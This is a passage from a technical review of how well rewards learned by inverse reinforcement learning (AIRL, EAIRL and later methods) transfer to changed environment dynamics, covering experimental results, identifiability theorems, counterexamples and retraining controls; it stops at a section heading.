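Fu and colleagues first ran this test on small random problems with 16 states and 4 actions. They drew the probabilities of moving between states at random, started every episode in state 1, and gave a true reward of 1 for any action in state 0. A planning algorithm can compute the best policy for any reward in problems this small, so a bad result can't come from poor training. State-only AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant, while state-action AIRL recovered a version of the advantage. When the researchers drew new transition probabilities, the best policy for the state-only reward was also the best for the true reward, but the policy for the state-action reward did only marginally better than acting at random.

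The other two experiments use the maze whose wall moves from one side to the other and the four-legged ant with two disabled front legs. The table gives the mean true return over five runs. GAN-GCL, a predecessor of AIRL, has a discriminator that classifies whole trajectories instead of single steps.

| Trained on, or moved | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL reward, state-only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward, state-action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
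| GAN-GCL reward, state-only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL reward, state-action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL's old policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Oracle | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the agent trained on the state-only AIRL reward did almost as well as the oracle. As in the worked example, the state-action reward encouraged new agents to take the old route, which the wall now blocked. These agents did slightly worse than GAIL's old policy, which was not retrained.

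The best policy for an ant with four working legs is to run sideways, but an ant with only two has to turn to face forward and crawl on its hind legs. The agent trained on the state-only AIRL reward learned to do this. None of the other methods made the ant move forward.

The ant's score of 130.3 is about 41% of the oracle's, but this percentage depends on where zero lies, and a percentage would make no sense in the maze, where all scores are negative. The table gives no score for a random policy, so we can use GAIL's old policy as the zero instead and set the oracle to 1. On this scale, state-only AIRL scores 0.98 in the maze and 0.51 on the ant. The maze result is close to a full pass. On the ant, the agent learned a new gait from the recovered reward but achieved only about half of the possible improvement.

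Making the reward state-only doesn't help an algorithm that learns a poor reward. GAN-GCL failed whether or not its reward was state-only. It had also failed at most of the ordinary imitation tasks, scoring −670.7 on the half-cheetah (a simulated two-legged runner), where the expert scored 1811.2.

Two details make the results harder to generalise. In the maze and ant tests, AIRL's g was linear (a weighted sum of its inputs). This may have helped, since a linear function can't fit many quirks of the training environment, but many tasks need a more complicated reward. Fu and colleagues chose their settings by grid search and don't say whether they used true return to compare them.

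### A state-action reward that passed

*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Qureshi, Yip and Boots, 2018) repeated the maze and ant tests with AIRL and its own method, EAIRL. EAIRL's reward depends on the action, but it transferred better than AIRL's state-only reward. The table shows mean true returns and standard deviations over five runs.

| Trained on | Maze | Ant |
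|---|---|---|
| AIRL reward, state-only | −8.07 ± 0.50 | 175.51 ± 27.31 |
| AIRL reward, state-action | −19.28 ± 2.03 | 46.12 ± 14.37 |
| EAIRL reward, state-action | −7.01 ± 0.61 | 348.43 ± 43.17 |
| True reward (oracle) | −4.98 ± 0.29 | 432.66 ± 14.38 |

The ant retrained with the state-only AIRL reward reached 41% of the oracle's score, which replicates Fu and colleagues' result well. With EAIRL, it reached 81%.

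EAIRL replaces AIRL's freely learned h with an estimate of empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's choice of action influences the state it reaches next. In a maze, empowerment is higher in an open space than in a dead end. To estimate it, the algorithm trains a network to infer the agent's action from the states before and after it. The policy's training also includes a term that favours empowerment. According to Qureshi and colleagues, a policy trained only to match the demonstrations settles too early on a narrow imitation, so the reward learned alongside it is valid only near the demonstrations.

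They attribute the state-only reward's weaker result on the ant to the true reward's penalty for large torques. A state-only reward can't represent this penalty, and they report that agents trained on it moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over. This is plausible, but it can't explain why EAIRL did so well, because AIRL's state-action reward can also represent the penalty and scored only 46. Most of EAIRL's improvement must come from something else, presumably the empowerment terms.

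It isn't clear why those terms should work. If training reached the ideal point, where the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere, the reward plus the shaping term would still equal the advantage. The reward would then be the advantage minus the shaping from empowerment, which is the true reward only if empowerment equals the value function. In a maze the two generally differ, because a cell's value depends on its distance from the goal, while its empowerment depends on how many ways out it has. This argument doesn't rule EAIRL out, because the policy's training includes an extra term that stops it from reaching the ideal point. But without a clear explanation of why it works, the case for EAIRL rests on two tests by the people who proposed it.

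### What a state-only reward costs

State-only AIRL does better than state-action AIRL on the transfer tests but worse on ordinary imitation tasks. The table gives the original agent's true return in the unchanged environment. Fu and colleagues used 50 demonstrations per task, and Qureshi and colleagues used 20.

| Task | Fu: expert | Fu: state-action | Fu: state-only | Qureshi: expert | Qureshi: state-action | Qureshi: state-only |
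|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1811.2 | 1839.8 | 891.9 | 2139.8 | 1826.3 | 121.1 |
| Ant | 1537.9 | 1238.6 | 1089.3 | 935.1 | 645.9 | 271.3 |
| Swimmer | 141.1 | 139.1 | 136.4 | 76.2 | 49.5 | 33.2 |
| Pendulum | −179.6 | −204.7 | −221.5 | −100.1 | −118.1 | −134.8 |

The state-only version did worse on every task in both papers, with the largest loss on the half-cheetah. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, its return on that task, normalised using a random policy's score of −988.4, fell from 1.01 to 0.67. In Qureshi and colleagues' experiments, the agent lost over 90% of its return.

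Fu and colleagues used the state-action version to show that AIRL imitates as well as GAIL, and the state-only version to show that its reward transfers. Neither version did both, so a user who wants a reusable reward should expect the state-only version's lower imitation scores.

AIRL's structure may explain the loss. In the state-only version, f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), so the action matters only through the state it leads to. Suppose the expert avoids a violent kick that would give it a faster stride, because the kick takes too much torque. To reproduce that choice, h must be lower for the faster stride than for the slower one. But from another position the expert may be able to reach the same fast stride with little torque, and there h must be higher for the faster stride, so no single h can reproduce both choices.

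### The same tests with a different learning algorithm

In *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arnob (2020) found that a state-only reward need not hurt performance so much. He combined AIRL's discriminator with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that reuses old experience, and with DAC's handling of episode endings. He compared four ways of computing the agent's reward, and the agent did best when trained directly on a state-only g, without h or the bonus for improbable actions. This comparison used only one task and one random seed, though the differences were large. The resulting agent did better than DAC on the hopper and the two-legged walker within a million steps, and about as well on the half-cheetah and the ant after two million.

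If a state-only reward can train a half-cheetah about as well as DAC does, the missing torque penalty probably isn't the only reason the return fell to 121 in Qureshi and colleagues' experiments. How the agent uses the reward during training probably matters too.

Good imitation with a state-only reward did not guarantee good transfer. Arnob's agent reached the goal in the maze with the moved wall, although the results varied a lot between runs. It failed on the disabled ant. Arnob suggests that the proportions of the ant's body may have suited Fu and colleagues' agent. The environment shrinks two legs, enlarges the other two, and reduces the gear ratio of the disabled joints from 150 to 1, which makes them about 150 times harder to move. He recommends testing more body shapes before drawing a conclusion.

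There are at least two other explanations. Zhang and colleagues blame the use of SAC while learning the reward. Arnob's procedure also differs from step 4 above, because he kept training the imitator's old policy instead of starting a new agent. He notes that an already trained policy doesn't explore much, and in the maze, starting episodes from random points along the expert's route helped. An ant that keeps trying to run sideways may never discover that crawling forward gets a high reward. In that case the agent would fail even if the frozen reward were fine.

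Arnob's experiments suggest that Fu and colleagues' 41% may overstate how well their reward transferred. He trained an oracle on the disabled ant with SAC, and it scored 1,089, more than three times the 315.5 of Fu and colleagues' oracle. If the environments are otherwise identical, the 130.3 from the state-only reward is only 12% of a score the ant can reach. An oracle's score reflects what one learning algorithm achieved in the time it had, so a recovered reward can appear to pass because the oracle was weak.

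### Tests that change something else

Other studies also retrain an agent but change something else between training and test. *BC-IRL* (2023) varies the task's configuration, such as the agent's start and goal positions. In its experiments, rewards from earlier inverse reinforcement learning methods overfit to the demonstrations. In the simplest task, a point has to move to the centre of a plane, so a good reward would guide the agent towards the centre from anywhere. A reward that only has to distinguish the expert's path from the agent's can be high along the expert's path and nearly arbitrary elsewhere.

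*BC-IRL* proposes an algorithm that updates a policy on the current reward, measures how closely that policy matches the demonstrations, and changes the reward so that the next policy will match them better. In the harder generalisation settings, agents trained on its rewards succeeded more than twice as often as those trained on rewards from the earlier methods. This is evidence against relying on an adversarially learned reward far from the demonstrations, even when the dynamics stay the same. It doesn't show how well agents trained on the new rewards would perform if a wall were moved.

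Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use Fu and colleagues' basic design. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) introduces a method called PIRO and tests its reward on a simulated lunar lander. PIRO learns the reward from landings in still air, and the test adds random wind. Pictures of individual landings show that the retrained lander mostly coped, with some failures. Comparing it with the old policy is especially important here because, unlike a moved wall, which makes the old route impossible, a light wind might not stop a lander trained in still air. The retrained lander's success would then be little evidence about the reward.

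*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses two weaknesses of such tests. A low score can come from a bad reward or from a new agent that failed to learn, and a single change in dynamics gives only one point of comparison. The experiment uses RecSim, a simulator in which users choose from lists of recommended items. The simulator is small enough to compute the best policy exactly for any reward, so a low score must come from the reward. The experimenters made each task's preferred genre scarcer in steps, which pushed the best policy further into states that the demonstrations rarely covered.

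The return of LowRank, the paper's own method, stayed about level as the share of time in such states grew. For every ten-percentage-point increase in that share, it changed by +2.6 points (95% confidence interval −3.2 to 8.3), while the returns of two competing methods, IQ-Learn and GenPQR, fell by 17.1 and 17.6 points. IQ-Learn was competitive when the dynamics were unchanged, so a test in the original environment would not have shown the difference. The experimenters also considered a grid of four rooms and a motorway simulator for this test. They rejected both, partly because ordinary demonstrations there already covered everything the reward depended on, so plausible changes in dynamics didn't take the agent anywhere new.

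*ConTraIRL* (2026) varies the dynamics and the goal together in four locomotion tasks and tests combinations absent from training. Because the goal changes too, the method learns from demonstrations across many contexts and has to separate the goal's effect on the expert's behavior from that of the dynamics. The score is still the true return of a policy trained on the learned reward.

Demonstrations under several dynamics also help when the goal stays the same. In the small maze, a second set of demonstrations with R open would show the expert going right, and the reward from the middle column of the table would no longer fit. Such demonstrations take a lot of effort to collect, so *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) uses an algorithm to select the dynamics under which to collect them. The algorithm first cycles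 through all the available dynamics to get a rough estimate of the reward, then collects demonstrations under whichever dynamics would most reduce the uncertainty in that estimate. In the paper's experiments, this greatly reduced the number of demonstrations needed for a reward that transfers.

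## How far beyond the tested environment does a passed transfer test reach?

A transfer test changes the dynamics in one particular way. In Fu and colleagues' maze, an agent trained on the state-only reward still found the goal after the wall had moved to the other side. The same reward could still fail with the wall somewhere else, or on a slippery floor, because a recovered reward can differ from the true one in ways that affect behavior only under certain changes in the dynamics.

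### What one set of demonstrations leaves open

The best-known difference of this kind is shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ can be any function of the state. Over an episode, the γΦ(s′) from each step cancels the discounted −Φ(s′) from the next. In an endless episode, only −Φ of the starting state remains. The agent can't influence where it starts, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. This holds under any dynamics, provided that the reward uses the state the agent actually reaches. The action-dependent reward in the small maze didn't meet this condition, because it stored the value of the state where each action used to lead.

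For a single, known set of dynamics, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out everything that an expert's policy leaves open. They assume that the expert maximises its return plus λ times the entropy of its policy, a measure of how random the policy is. Such an expert takes every action sometimes and better actions more often, so its action probabilities reveal how much better one action is than another. (Without this assumption, even a reward that is the same everywhere would fit any behaviour.) Now choose any number v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward makes π the expert's best policy and v(s) the value it expects from each state:

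r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · Σ P(s′|s, a) · v(s′)

where the sum runs over the next states s′ and P(s′|s, a) is the probability of reaching s′. Since v was arbitrary, one number per state remains free, even for someone who knows the expert's policy perfectly. In Fu and colleagues' random problems, with 16 states and 4 actions, a state-action reward has 64 entries. The policy supplies 48 independent facts about them, which leaves 16 degrees of freedom.

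A state-only reward has just 16 entries, so 48 facts could be enough to determine it. Fu and colleagues' theorems concern when they are.

### Disentangled rewards and linked states

Fu and colleagues call a reward r′ disentangled, with respect to a true reward r and a set of dynamics, if r′ and r have the same optimal policy under every dynamics in the set. Because the definition covers only that set, a reward that is disentangled for every position of a wall may still have a different optimal policy from the true reward on a slippery floor.

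"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proves two theorems for a true reward that depends only on the state. One is that a reward disentangled for *all* dynamics must also depend only on the state. The proof uses an example reward with the same fault as the one in the small maze. It gives reward for an action, so it misleads a new agent once that action leads somewhere else.

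The other theorem would let a transfer result apply beyond the tested environment. It assumes that the learned reward is state-only, that it produces the expert's policy in the training environment, and that the training dynamics link all the states. Under these assumptions, the learned reward equals the true one plus a constant and is disentangled for all dynamics. A transfer test would then only have to check that training had come close enough to the theorem's ideal case.

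Two states are linked if some state can lead to both of them in a single step. If x is linked to y and y to z, then x is also linked to z. The condition can fail in ordinary environments. On a grid coloured like a chessboard, where every action moves the agent by one tile, no black tile is linked to a white one. Adding 1 to the reward of every black tile doesn't change which behaviour is best there, because the agent alternates between colours whatever it does. But if a later version of the grid lets the agent stand still, it will prefer to stand on black tiles. A single tile where the agent could stay put during training, for instance by bumping into a wall, would have linked the two colours.

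The ant violates another of the theorem's assumptions because its true reward includes a torque penalty, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem also assumes that the learned reward produces the expert's policy in every state, including those the demonstrations never visit.

### A counterexample with two rooms

The theorem is false as stated, even when its assumptions hold. A counterexample has two rooms, one red and one blue. The agent has two actions, and each leads to either room with probability 1/2. The true reward is 0 in the red room and 1 in the blue room, and the learned reward swaps these values.

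The action doesn't affect which room comes next, so an expert that values randomness picks evenly between the two actions under either reward. The rooms are linked because each can lead to both, so by the theorem the two rewards should differ only by a constant. However, they differ by +1 in one room and −1 in the other. If the dynamics change so that the action decides which room comes next, an agent trained on the true reward goes to the blue room and an agent trained on the learned reward goes to the red one.

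The error is in one step of the proof. Let f(s) be the value of a state under the true reward minus its value under the learned reward. Fu and colleagues correctly derive that, for every action,

r′(s) − r(s) = γ · (average of f over the next state) − f(s)

The left side doesn't depend on the action, so the average of f must be the same after every action. They conclude that f has the same value in all the states that can follow s. That is right if each action leads to one state with certainty, because the average is then the value of f in that state. If actions have random outcomes, only the averages have to be equal. In the example, f is −1 in the red room and +1 in the blue one, and it averages 0 after both actions.

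The theorem therefore needs either a stronger condition on the dynamics or deterministic dynamics, which Fu and colleagues assume for their separate result about what AIRL's g and h converge to. The equation suggests a stronger condition if P₁, P₂, … are the matrices of transition probabilities under each action. Equal averages mean that (P₁ − P₂)f = 0, and likewise for the other actions. A constant f always satisfies these equations, because probabilities add up to 1. If nothing else satisfies them, the reward is determined up to a constant. This is the case when the matrix made by stacking P₁ − P₂, P₁ − P₃ and so on has rank |S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states and the rank is the number of independent equations. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) states this condition for recovering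 a state-only reward from a single expert, and credits it to Cao and colleagues.

In the two rooms, both actions have the same matrix, so the rank is 0 when it should be 1. For deterministic dynamics, the rank condition reduces to Fu and colleagues' linked-states condition. It also explains why state-only AIRL recovered the true reward in their random problems, even though actions there had random outcomes, because 48 randomly drawn equations almost certainly include the 15 independent ones required.

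### A repair that doesn't work

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a different condition. They consider linked states too restrictive and too hard to verify, and replace them with

rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

where P is the transition matrix averaged over the expert's actions and I is the identity matrix. Their proof goes as follows.

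1. Write b for r′ − r, so that b(s) equals γ times the average of f over the next state, minus f(s), for every action.
2. Average over the expert's actions, which gives b = (γP − I)f.
3. Suppose that γP − I has rank |S| − 1. The equation (γP − I)f = 0 then has a single family of solutions, and as γ approaches 1 these approach the constants.
4. Conclude that f is constant. It follows that b is constant too.

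The supposition in step 3 can hold only when γ = 1. Multiplying f by P replaces each entry with an average of f's entries, so the largest magnitude among the entries of γPf is at most γ times the largest in f. When γ is below 1, only f = 0 can therefore satisfy γPf = f, so γP − I has full rank.

Even at γ = 1, step 4 doesn't follow. The constants solve the equation in which b is zero, but b is the unknown difference between the rewards, and nobody has shown that it is zero. Any f produces some b. In the original argument, f was constrained because different actions had to give the same b, and the averaging in step 2 loses that information.

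The two rooms meet the condition at γ = 1. Every entry of P is 1/2 and P − I has rank 1, yet the conclusion is false. Zhang and colleagues assume a single best action in each state, which, taken literally, excludes this example because its two actions tie. But they say in the same footnote that they make the assumption only for simplicity and that ties would not affect the results. The two rooms are a counterexample to that claim.

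Adding a third, grey room that is worth 0 under both rewards removes the tie. From any room, the agent can either toss a coin that sends it to the red or the blue room, or walk to the grey one. Tossing the coin is now strictly better under both rewards, because it earns 1/2 on average. All states are linked, each room has a single best action, and P − I has rank 2, as the condition requires. Once the agent can choose between red and blue, it still goes to opposite rooms under the two rewards.

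The condition isn't necessary either. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which contains the same rank argument, Zhang and colleagues give an example meant to show that linking is too weak. It has three states. The agent never leaves two of them, and from the third it moves to each of the three with probability 1/3, so P − I has rank 1 and their condition fails. If every action has this random outcome, the demonstrations don't determine the reward. But if each of three actions leads with certainty to a different state, and the expert chooses evenly among them, P is exactly the same. The dynamics are then deterministic, all states are linked, and the demonstrations determine a state-only reward up to a constant. So no condition on P alone can separate the cases in which a reward transfers from those in which it doesn't.

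Zhang and colleagues also show that a large, randomly drawn P nearly always meets their condition, and check this in simulations with 900 and 2,500 states. They infer that when a reward from AIRL transfers poorly, the cause must be the reinforcement learning algorithm used in training. The result about random matrices may well be sound, but their condition doesn't guarantee transfer, so only their experiments with different algorithms can support the inference.

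### Demonstrations under several dynamics

Watching the expert in more than one environment is a more dependable way to determine a reward. Cao and colleagues show that demonstrations under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics, or with two different discount factors under suitable dynamics, determine the reward up to a constant, even when the reward depends on the action.

The red and blue rooms show why. The expert may care about the actions themselves, for instance because one takes more effort. When both actions lead to a random room, any preference between them must come from the effort. In a second environment, where the action decides the room, the expert's preference combines the effort with the value of the chosen room. We can subtract the effort, which we know from the first environment, to find how much more the expert values one room than the other.

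Rolland and colleagues turn this into a test that a computer can run. The unknowns are the values of all states in each of the two environments, 2|S| numbers, and the requirement that both experts share one reward gives a linear equation for every state and action. The reward is determined up to a constant if and only if the matrix of these equations has rank 2|S| − 1. For the two versions of the red and blue rooms, there are four unknowns and the rank is 3, so the condition holds. The test assumes that both experts are optimal and that the transition probabilities are known.

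Some rewards cannot be fully determined, however many experts one observes. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with an exogenous variable, such as the weather, which changes over time unaffected by the agent or the rest of the environment. Nobody can infer from a courier's driving whether she enjoys sunshine for its own sake, because her choice of route doesn't affect the weather. Not knowing this does no harm as long as the weather stays beyond her control, so a reward can transfer to many environments without being fully determined.

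A practical weakness of the rank test is that it only returns yes or no. In the three-room example, a second environment might have a slightly biased coin, with a 40% chance of the red room and 60% of the blue. The fair coin lets us compare the average of red and blue with grey, and the biased coin lets us compare 0.4 times red plus 0.6 times blue with grey. Subtracting the first comparison from the second leaves 0.1 times the difference between blue and red. This determines the reward in principle, but recovering the difference means dividing by 0.1, which multiplies an error in either estimate by ten.

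Principal angles measure how close two environments are to this kind of redundancy. For each environment, the reward changes that leave the expert's policy unchanged form a flat space through the origin, such as a line or a plane. The smallest principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one space and a direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the pair already found, and so on. An angle of zero means that some reward change leaves the expert's policy unchanged in both environments. Adding a constant to the reward always gives one such zero, which is harmless.

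Apart from the constant, the only change to a state-only reward that the fair coin misses is raising red and lowering blue by the same amount. The change that the biased coin misses is about 7 degrees away from that one. In an environment where the agent can only choose between the red and blue rooms, the expert's behaviour gives no information about the grey room, and the missed change is at 90 degrees to the one the fair coin misses. That environment therefore complements the fair coin much better than a biased coin does.

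### Imitation error and reward error

These angles suggest a distinction between imitation error and reward error that neither discriminator scores nor returns in the training environment reveal. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies the optimisation problem underlying GAIL, for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. It measures imitation error as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the expert's and the learner's trajectory distributions. It measures reward error as the distance between the learned weights and the best ones, with each direction scaled by how strongly the policy responds to changes along it.

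With enough demonstrations, and if some reward in the class fits the expert exactly, the two errors are equal up to constant factors. Both shrink in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations. But the reward error is weighted by how strongly the policy reacts to reward changes in the training environment, so an excellent imitation doesn't guarantee a reward that transfers. Suppose the policy reacts with a strength of 1 to one change in the reward and 0.01 to another. A weighted squared error of 0.0001 then allows the learned reward to be off by 0.01 in the first case and by 0.1 in the second. If the policy doesn't react at all, the reward can be off by any amount. With the fair coin, we could get a near-perfect imitation from a million demonstrations and still not know whether red or blue is worth more.

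A retraining control can't detect such an error either, because it uses the same environment with the same weighting. A transfer test can, but only if the changed dynamics make the error affect the policy. The results on rates are purely theoretical. They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which AIRL with a neural network for g does not.

### Worst-case loss over many dynamics

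Fu and colleagues' definition of a disentangled reward has no room for near misses, since the optimal policies either coincide or they don't. Villin and colleagues use a graded definition. For each set of dynamics P, take the policy that is optimal for the learned reward, and measure how much true return it gives up compared with the policy that is optimal for the true reward. The reward transfers as well as its worst result:

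worst-case loss = max over P of [ best true return under P − true return of the policy trained on r′ under P ]

Both returns include the bonus for randomness. The paper bounds this loss for its own algorithm, which chooses the dynamics in which the expert demonstrates. The bound is the sum of two terms. The first shrinks with more demonstrations. The second covers directions of the reward that matter under P but cannot be inferred from demonstrations under any of the training dynamics, so more demonstrations under those dynamics do not reduce it.

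Their experiments use randomly generated problems with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner receives 100 demonstrations from one or more of ten training dynamics, and the experimenters then measure its worst loss over 1,000 unseen dynamics. They use principal angles to build the training sets. In the "uniform" sets, rewards transfer poorly between any two of the ten dynamics, while in the "arbitrary" sets, some pairs are close and others far apart. The table gives the worst-case loss times 100, averaged over 20 runs.

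| Method | Training dynamics | Uniform set | Arbitrary set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active selection from the start | Several, chosen by expected information | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active selection after a warm-up | Several | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design (an earlier method) | Several, chosen to expose a bad reward | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, taking turns | All ten in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
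| Inverse reinforcement learning | One | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL | One | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Behavioural cloning | One | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| RIME (one policy meant to be robust) | Several | 4.91 | 24.47 |

On the uniform sets, most of the improvement came from using more than one environment. Taking turns among environments cut the loss from 18.18 to 3.15, and choosing them deliberately reduced it only slightly more. Selection mattered more on the arbitrary sets, because taking turns uses many demonstrations on environments that provide similar information.

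Among the methods that used one environment, behavioural cloning had a lower worst-case loss than the reward learned from the same kind of data, so learning a reward does not guarantee better transfer than learning a policy. The learned reward may have done worse partly because rewards in this experiment could depend on the action. The experiment did not test AIRL with a state-only reward. GAIL did worst, which is expected if its row shows agents trained on the discriminator's output, since that output is not meant to be used after training.

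In a second experiment, on 100 random 49-tile mazes, active selection without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that cycling through the mazes reached with 100. It often selected mazes that no agent could solve. If walls cut off every goal, an expert that values randomness wanders evenly over the tiles it can reach, which shows that those tiles are all worth the same. An environment can therefore be good for learning a reward even if it looks useless for demonstrating the task.

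The setting is favourable because the problems are small enough for exact planning and the learner knows both the features from which the reward is built and how strongly the expert values randomness (the expert's temperature). Villin and colleagues show that a wrong temperature adds an error proportional to how far the expert is from optimal. They leave neural networks and larger environments to future work. The losses are in units of return rather than a share of the achievable return, so readers can use them to rank the methods but not to judge how serious a loss of 12.63 would be.

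### What passes and failures establish

Passing one test shows that any errors in the reward did little harm under the dynamics tested. A wrong reward can still pass, as the three-room example shows. Suppose training uses the fair coin, and the test makes the walk to the grey room unreliable, so that one time in ten it ends in a coin toss. The learned reward passes this test perfectly even though it has red and blue the wrong way round.

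A pass is stronger evidence when theory supports it. If the true reward depends only on the state, and the training dynamics are deterministic and link all states, then a learned state-only reward that reproduces the expert's policy everywhere can't have a hidden error of this kind. A maze roughly meets these conditions, so the pass in Fu and colleagues' maze is some evidence about other mazes. The theory doesn't cover the ant's partial success, because the torque penalty makes the true reward depend on actions too.

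One failed test is more conclusive than one pass, provided that the new agent was trained well enough to find the best policy for the learned reward. It shows that the reward is not disentangled for any set of dynamics that includes the tested ones. The reward may still work for a smaller set that excludes them, such as mazes in which the wall moves by only a tile. A failure also doesn't necessarily mean that the algorithm chose badly among the rewards available to it, because there may be no state-only reward that passes if the true reward depends on the action.

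How much a series of transfer tests shows depends on how the experimenter picks them. If the experimenter draws them at random from the dynamics that matter to the user, standard statistics can limit how often the learned reward or policy is likely to fail across those dynamics. At the usual 95% confidence level, a single pass is compatible with failure in up to 95% of them, ten passes out of ten with failure in up to 26%, and 1,000 out of 1,000 with failure in up to 0.3%. These limits do not apply to kinds of dynamics that the experimenter never draws.

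Well-chosen tests can establish more than random ones, because the results on several experts also apply to testing. Suppose the true and learned rewards have the same optimal policy in the training environment and in one test environment, and the two environments satisfy Rolland and colleagues' rank condition. Then the rewards differ by at most a constant, so they agree under all dynamics. One test at a wide angle to the training environment can therefore establish more than many tests in environments similar to the training one.

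This requires the policies to agree in every state, including how often they choose the inferior actions. Transfer tests usually compare returns, which is a much weaker check. In a maze, any reward that brings the agent to the goal by a short route passes, even if it greatly overvalues a tile the agent has no reason to approach given the current walls. An experimenter who can compute or record the policies would learn more by comparing them directly, at least in environments small enough for the true reward's optimal policy to be known.

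## What besides the reward can decide the result of a transfer test?

When a new agent fails under changed dynamics, the same reward might also have failed to train it in the original environment. Training a new agent in the original environment with that reward would test this, but the tables in Fu and colleagues' paper include no such control. For the ant, they list the original agent's return in the unchanged environment and the new agent's return in the changed one, so both the agent and the environment differ between the two results.

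### Rewards that fail to train a second agent

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) made this control their main experiment in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They learned rewards from preferences rather than demonstrations. In this method, a judge compares two short recordings of the agent and picks the better one, and the algorithm fits a reward that explains the choices. The judge was a program with access to the true reward, and it chose at random with probabilities that depended on the difference in true return. It picked a recording whose return was 2 points higher with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%. As in AIRL, the original agent trains on a reward that is still changing, and its behaviour supplies data for the next update.

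They first used the seals version of HalfCheetah. They trained the original agents for between 1 million and 8 million steps, but always learned each reward from 2,000 comparisons of 50-step recordings. For each training length, they learned ten rewards, froze them, and trained five new agents on each with the same reinforcement learning algorithm as before (SAC). Original agents that trained longer had higher true returns, but the new agents trained on their rewards had lower ones, so judging the rewards by the original agents' returns would have favored the worse rewards.

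McKinney and colleagues suggest that the recordings explain this. Nearly all the recordings from the 8-million-step run they examined showed good running, while those from a 1-million-step run ranged from bad to good. A new agent starts with random movements, and a reward trained on very few comparisons between bad running and slightly better running can't help it improve. This is a hypothesis, because the experiment varied the training time and not the recordings. Training a reward on the long runs with added comparisons from the short ones would test it.

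Their second environment isolates a different cause. It is a 20-by-20 grid in which a wall with a narrow gap separates an inside room from an outside room, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. The experimenters computed the new agents' policies directly from the learned reward, so a low return can't come from poor training. When the reward was a single network, some new agents did much better than the original ones, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the reward was the average of five networks, each trained on a resampled set of comparisons, every new agent did at least as well as the original. The original agents did about equally well with both kinds of reward.

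The original agents mostly stayed inside, so the comparisons included little data from the outside room, and some networks mistakenly gave high rewards to cells there. An agent that already stays inside never finds these cells, but a new agent that plans over the whole grid goes straight to them. These rewards depended only on the state, so a state-only reward doesn't prevent the problem. Averaging the five networks' rewards makes such mistakes smaller. If the networks' errors were independent and equally large, averaging would reduce the standard deviation of the error by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

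Both causes could affect AIRL. Late in training, its discriminator also receives mostly good behaviour, and it learns little about states that neither the expert nor the agent visits. Demonstrations may be a worse source than preferences, which at least show which of two bad behaviours is worse. But these experiments can't tell us how large the effect is in AIRL, and McKinney and colleagues doubt that the same remedies would work on larger tasks.

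One remedy is to collect data on whatever the current reward leads a policy to do. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) does this for hand-written rewards. Each round optimises a policy for the current reward, collects preferences between its behaviour and that of a reference policy, and learns a correction to add to the original reward. Where the preferences contradict that reward, the method tends to lower the reward of the worse behaviour instead of raising that of the better one, which suits mistakes like the ones in the outside room. On benchmarks with flawed rewards, it needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. A similar loop for AIRL would train a new agent on the frozen reward and give its episodes to the discriminator as further examples of the agent's behaviour.

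### A retraining control on demonstrations

*f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) reports a retraining control on four locomotion tasks for rewards learned from demonstrations. Its algorithm alternates between training a policy on the current reward and adjusting the reward to bring the policy's distribution of states closer to the expert's. The paper compares this algorithm with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (MaxEnt IRL), an older method that looks for the reward under which the demonstrations are most probable. The table gives returns as a share of the expert's, for rewards learned from one demonstration. The f-IRL columns average three versions of the algorithm.

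| Task | MaxEnt IRL, original agent | MaxEnt IRL, new agent | f-IRL, original agent | f-IRL, new agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Walker2d | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| Ant | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

Both methods pass. On the ant, the new agents did better than the original ones, probably because the new ones trained to convergence on a fixed reward. The original agent's return can therefore make a reward look worse than it is, as well as better.

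Ni and colleagues also state that rewards from adversarial imitation can't train a new policy from scratch, but their evidence on AIRL is thin. They tested only one AIRL reward, on HalfCheetah, and the new agent scored −0.03. The original agent had reached only 0.19, so this reward was bad from the start. On the other three tasks, AIRL did so poorly that they didn't retrain anything. They had replaced AIRL's usual algorithm, TRPO, with SAC, and report that this version performed badly even after a lot of tuning.

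### The reinforcement learning algorithm

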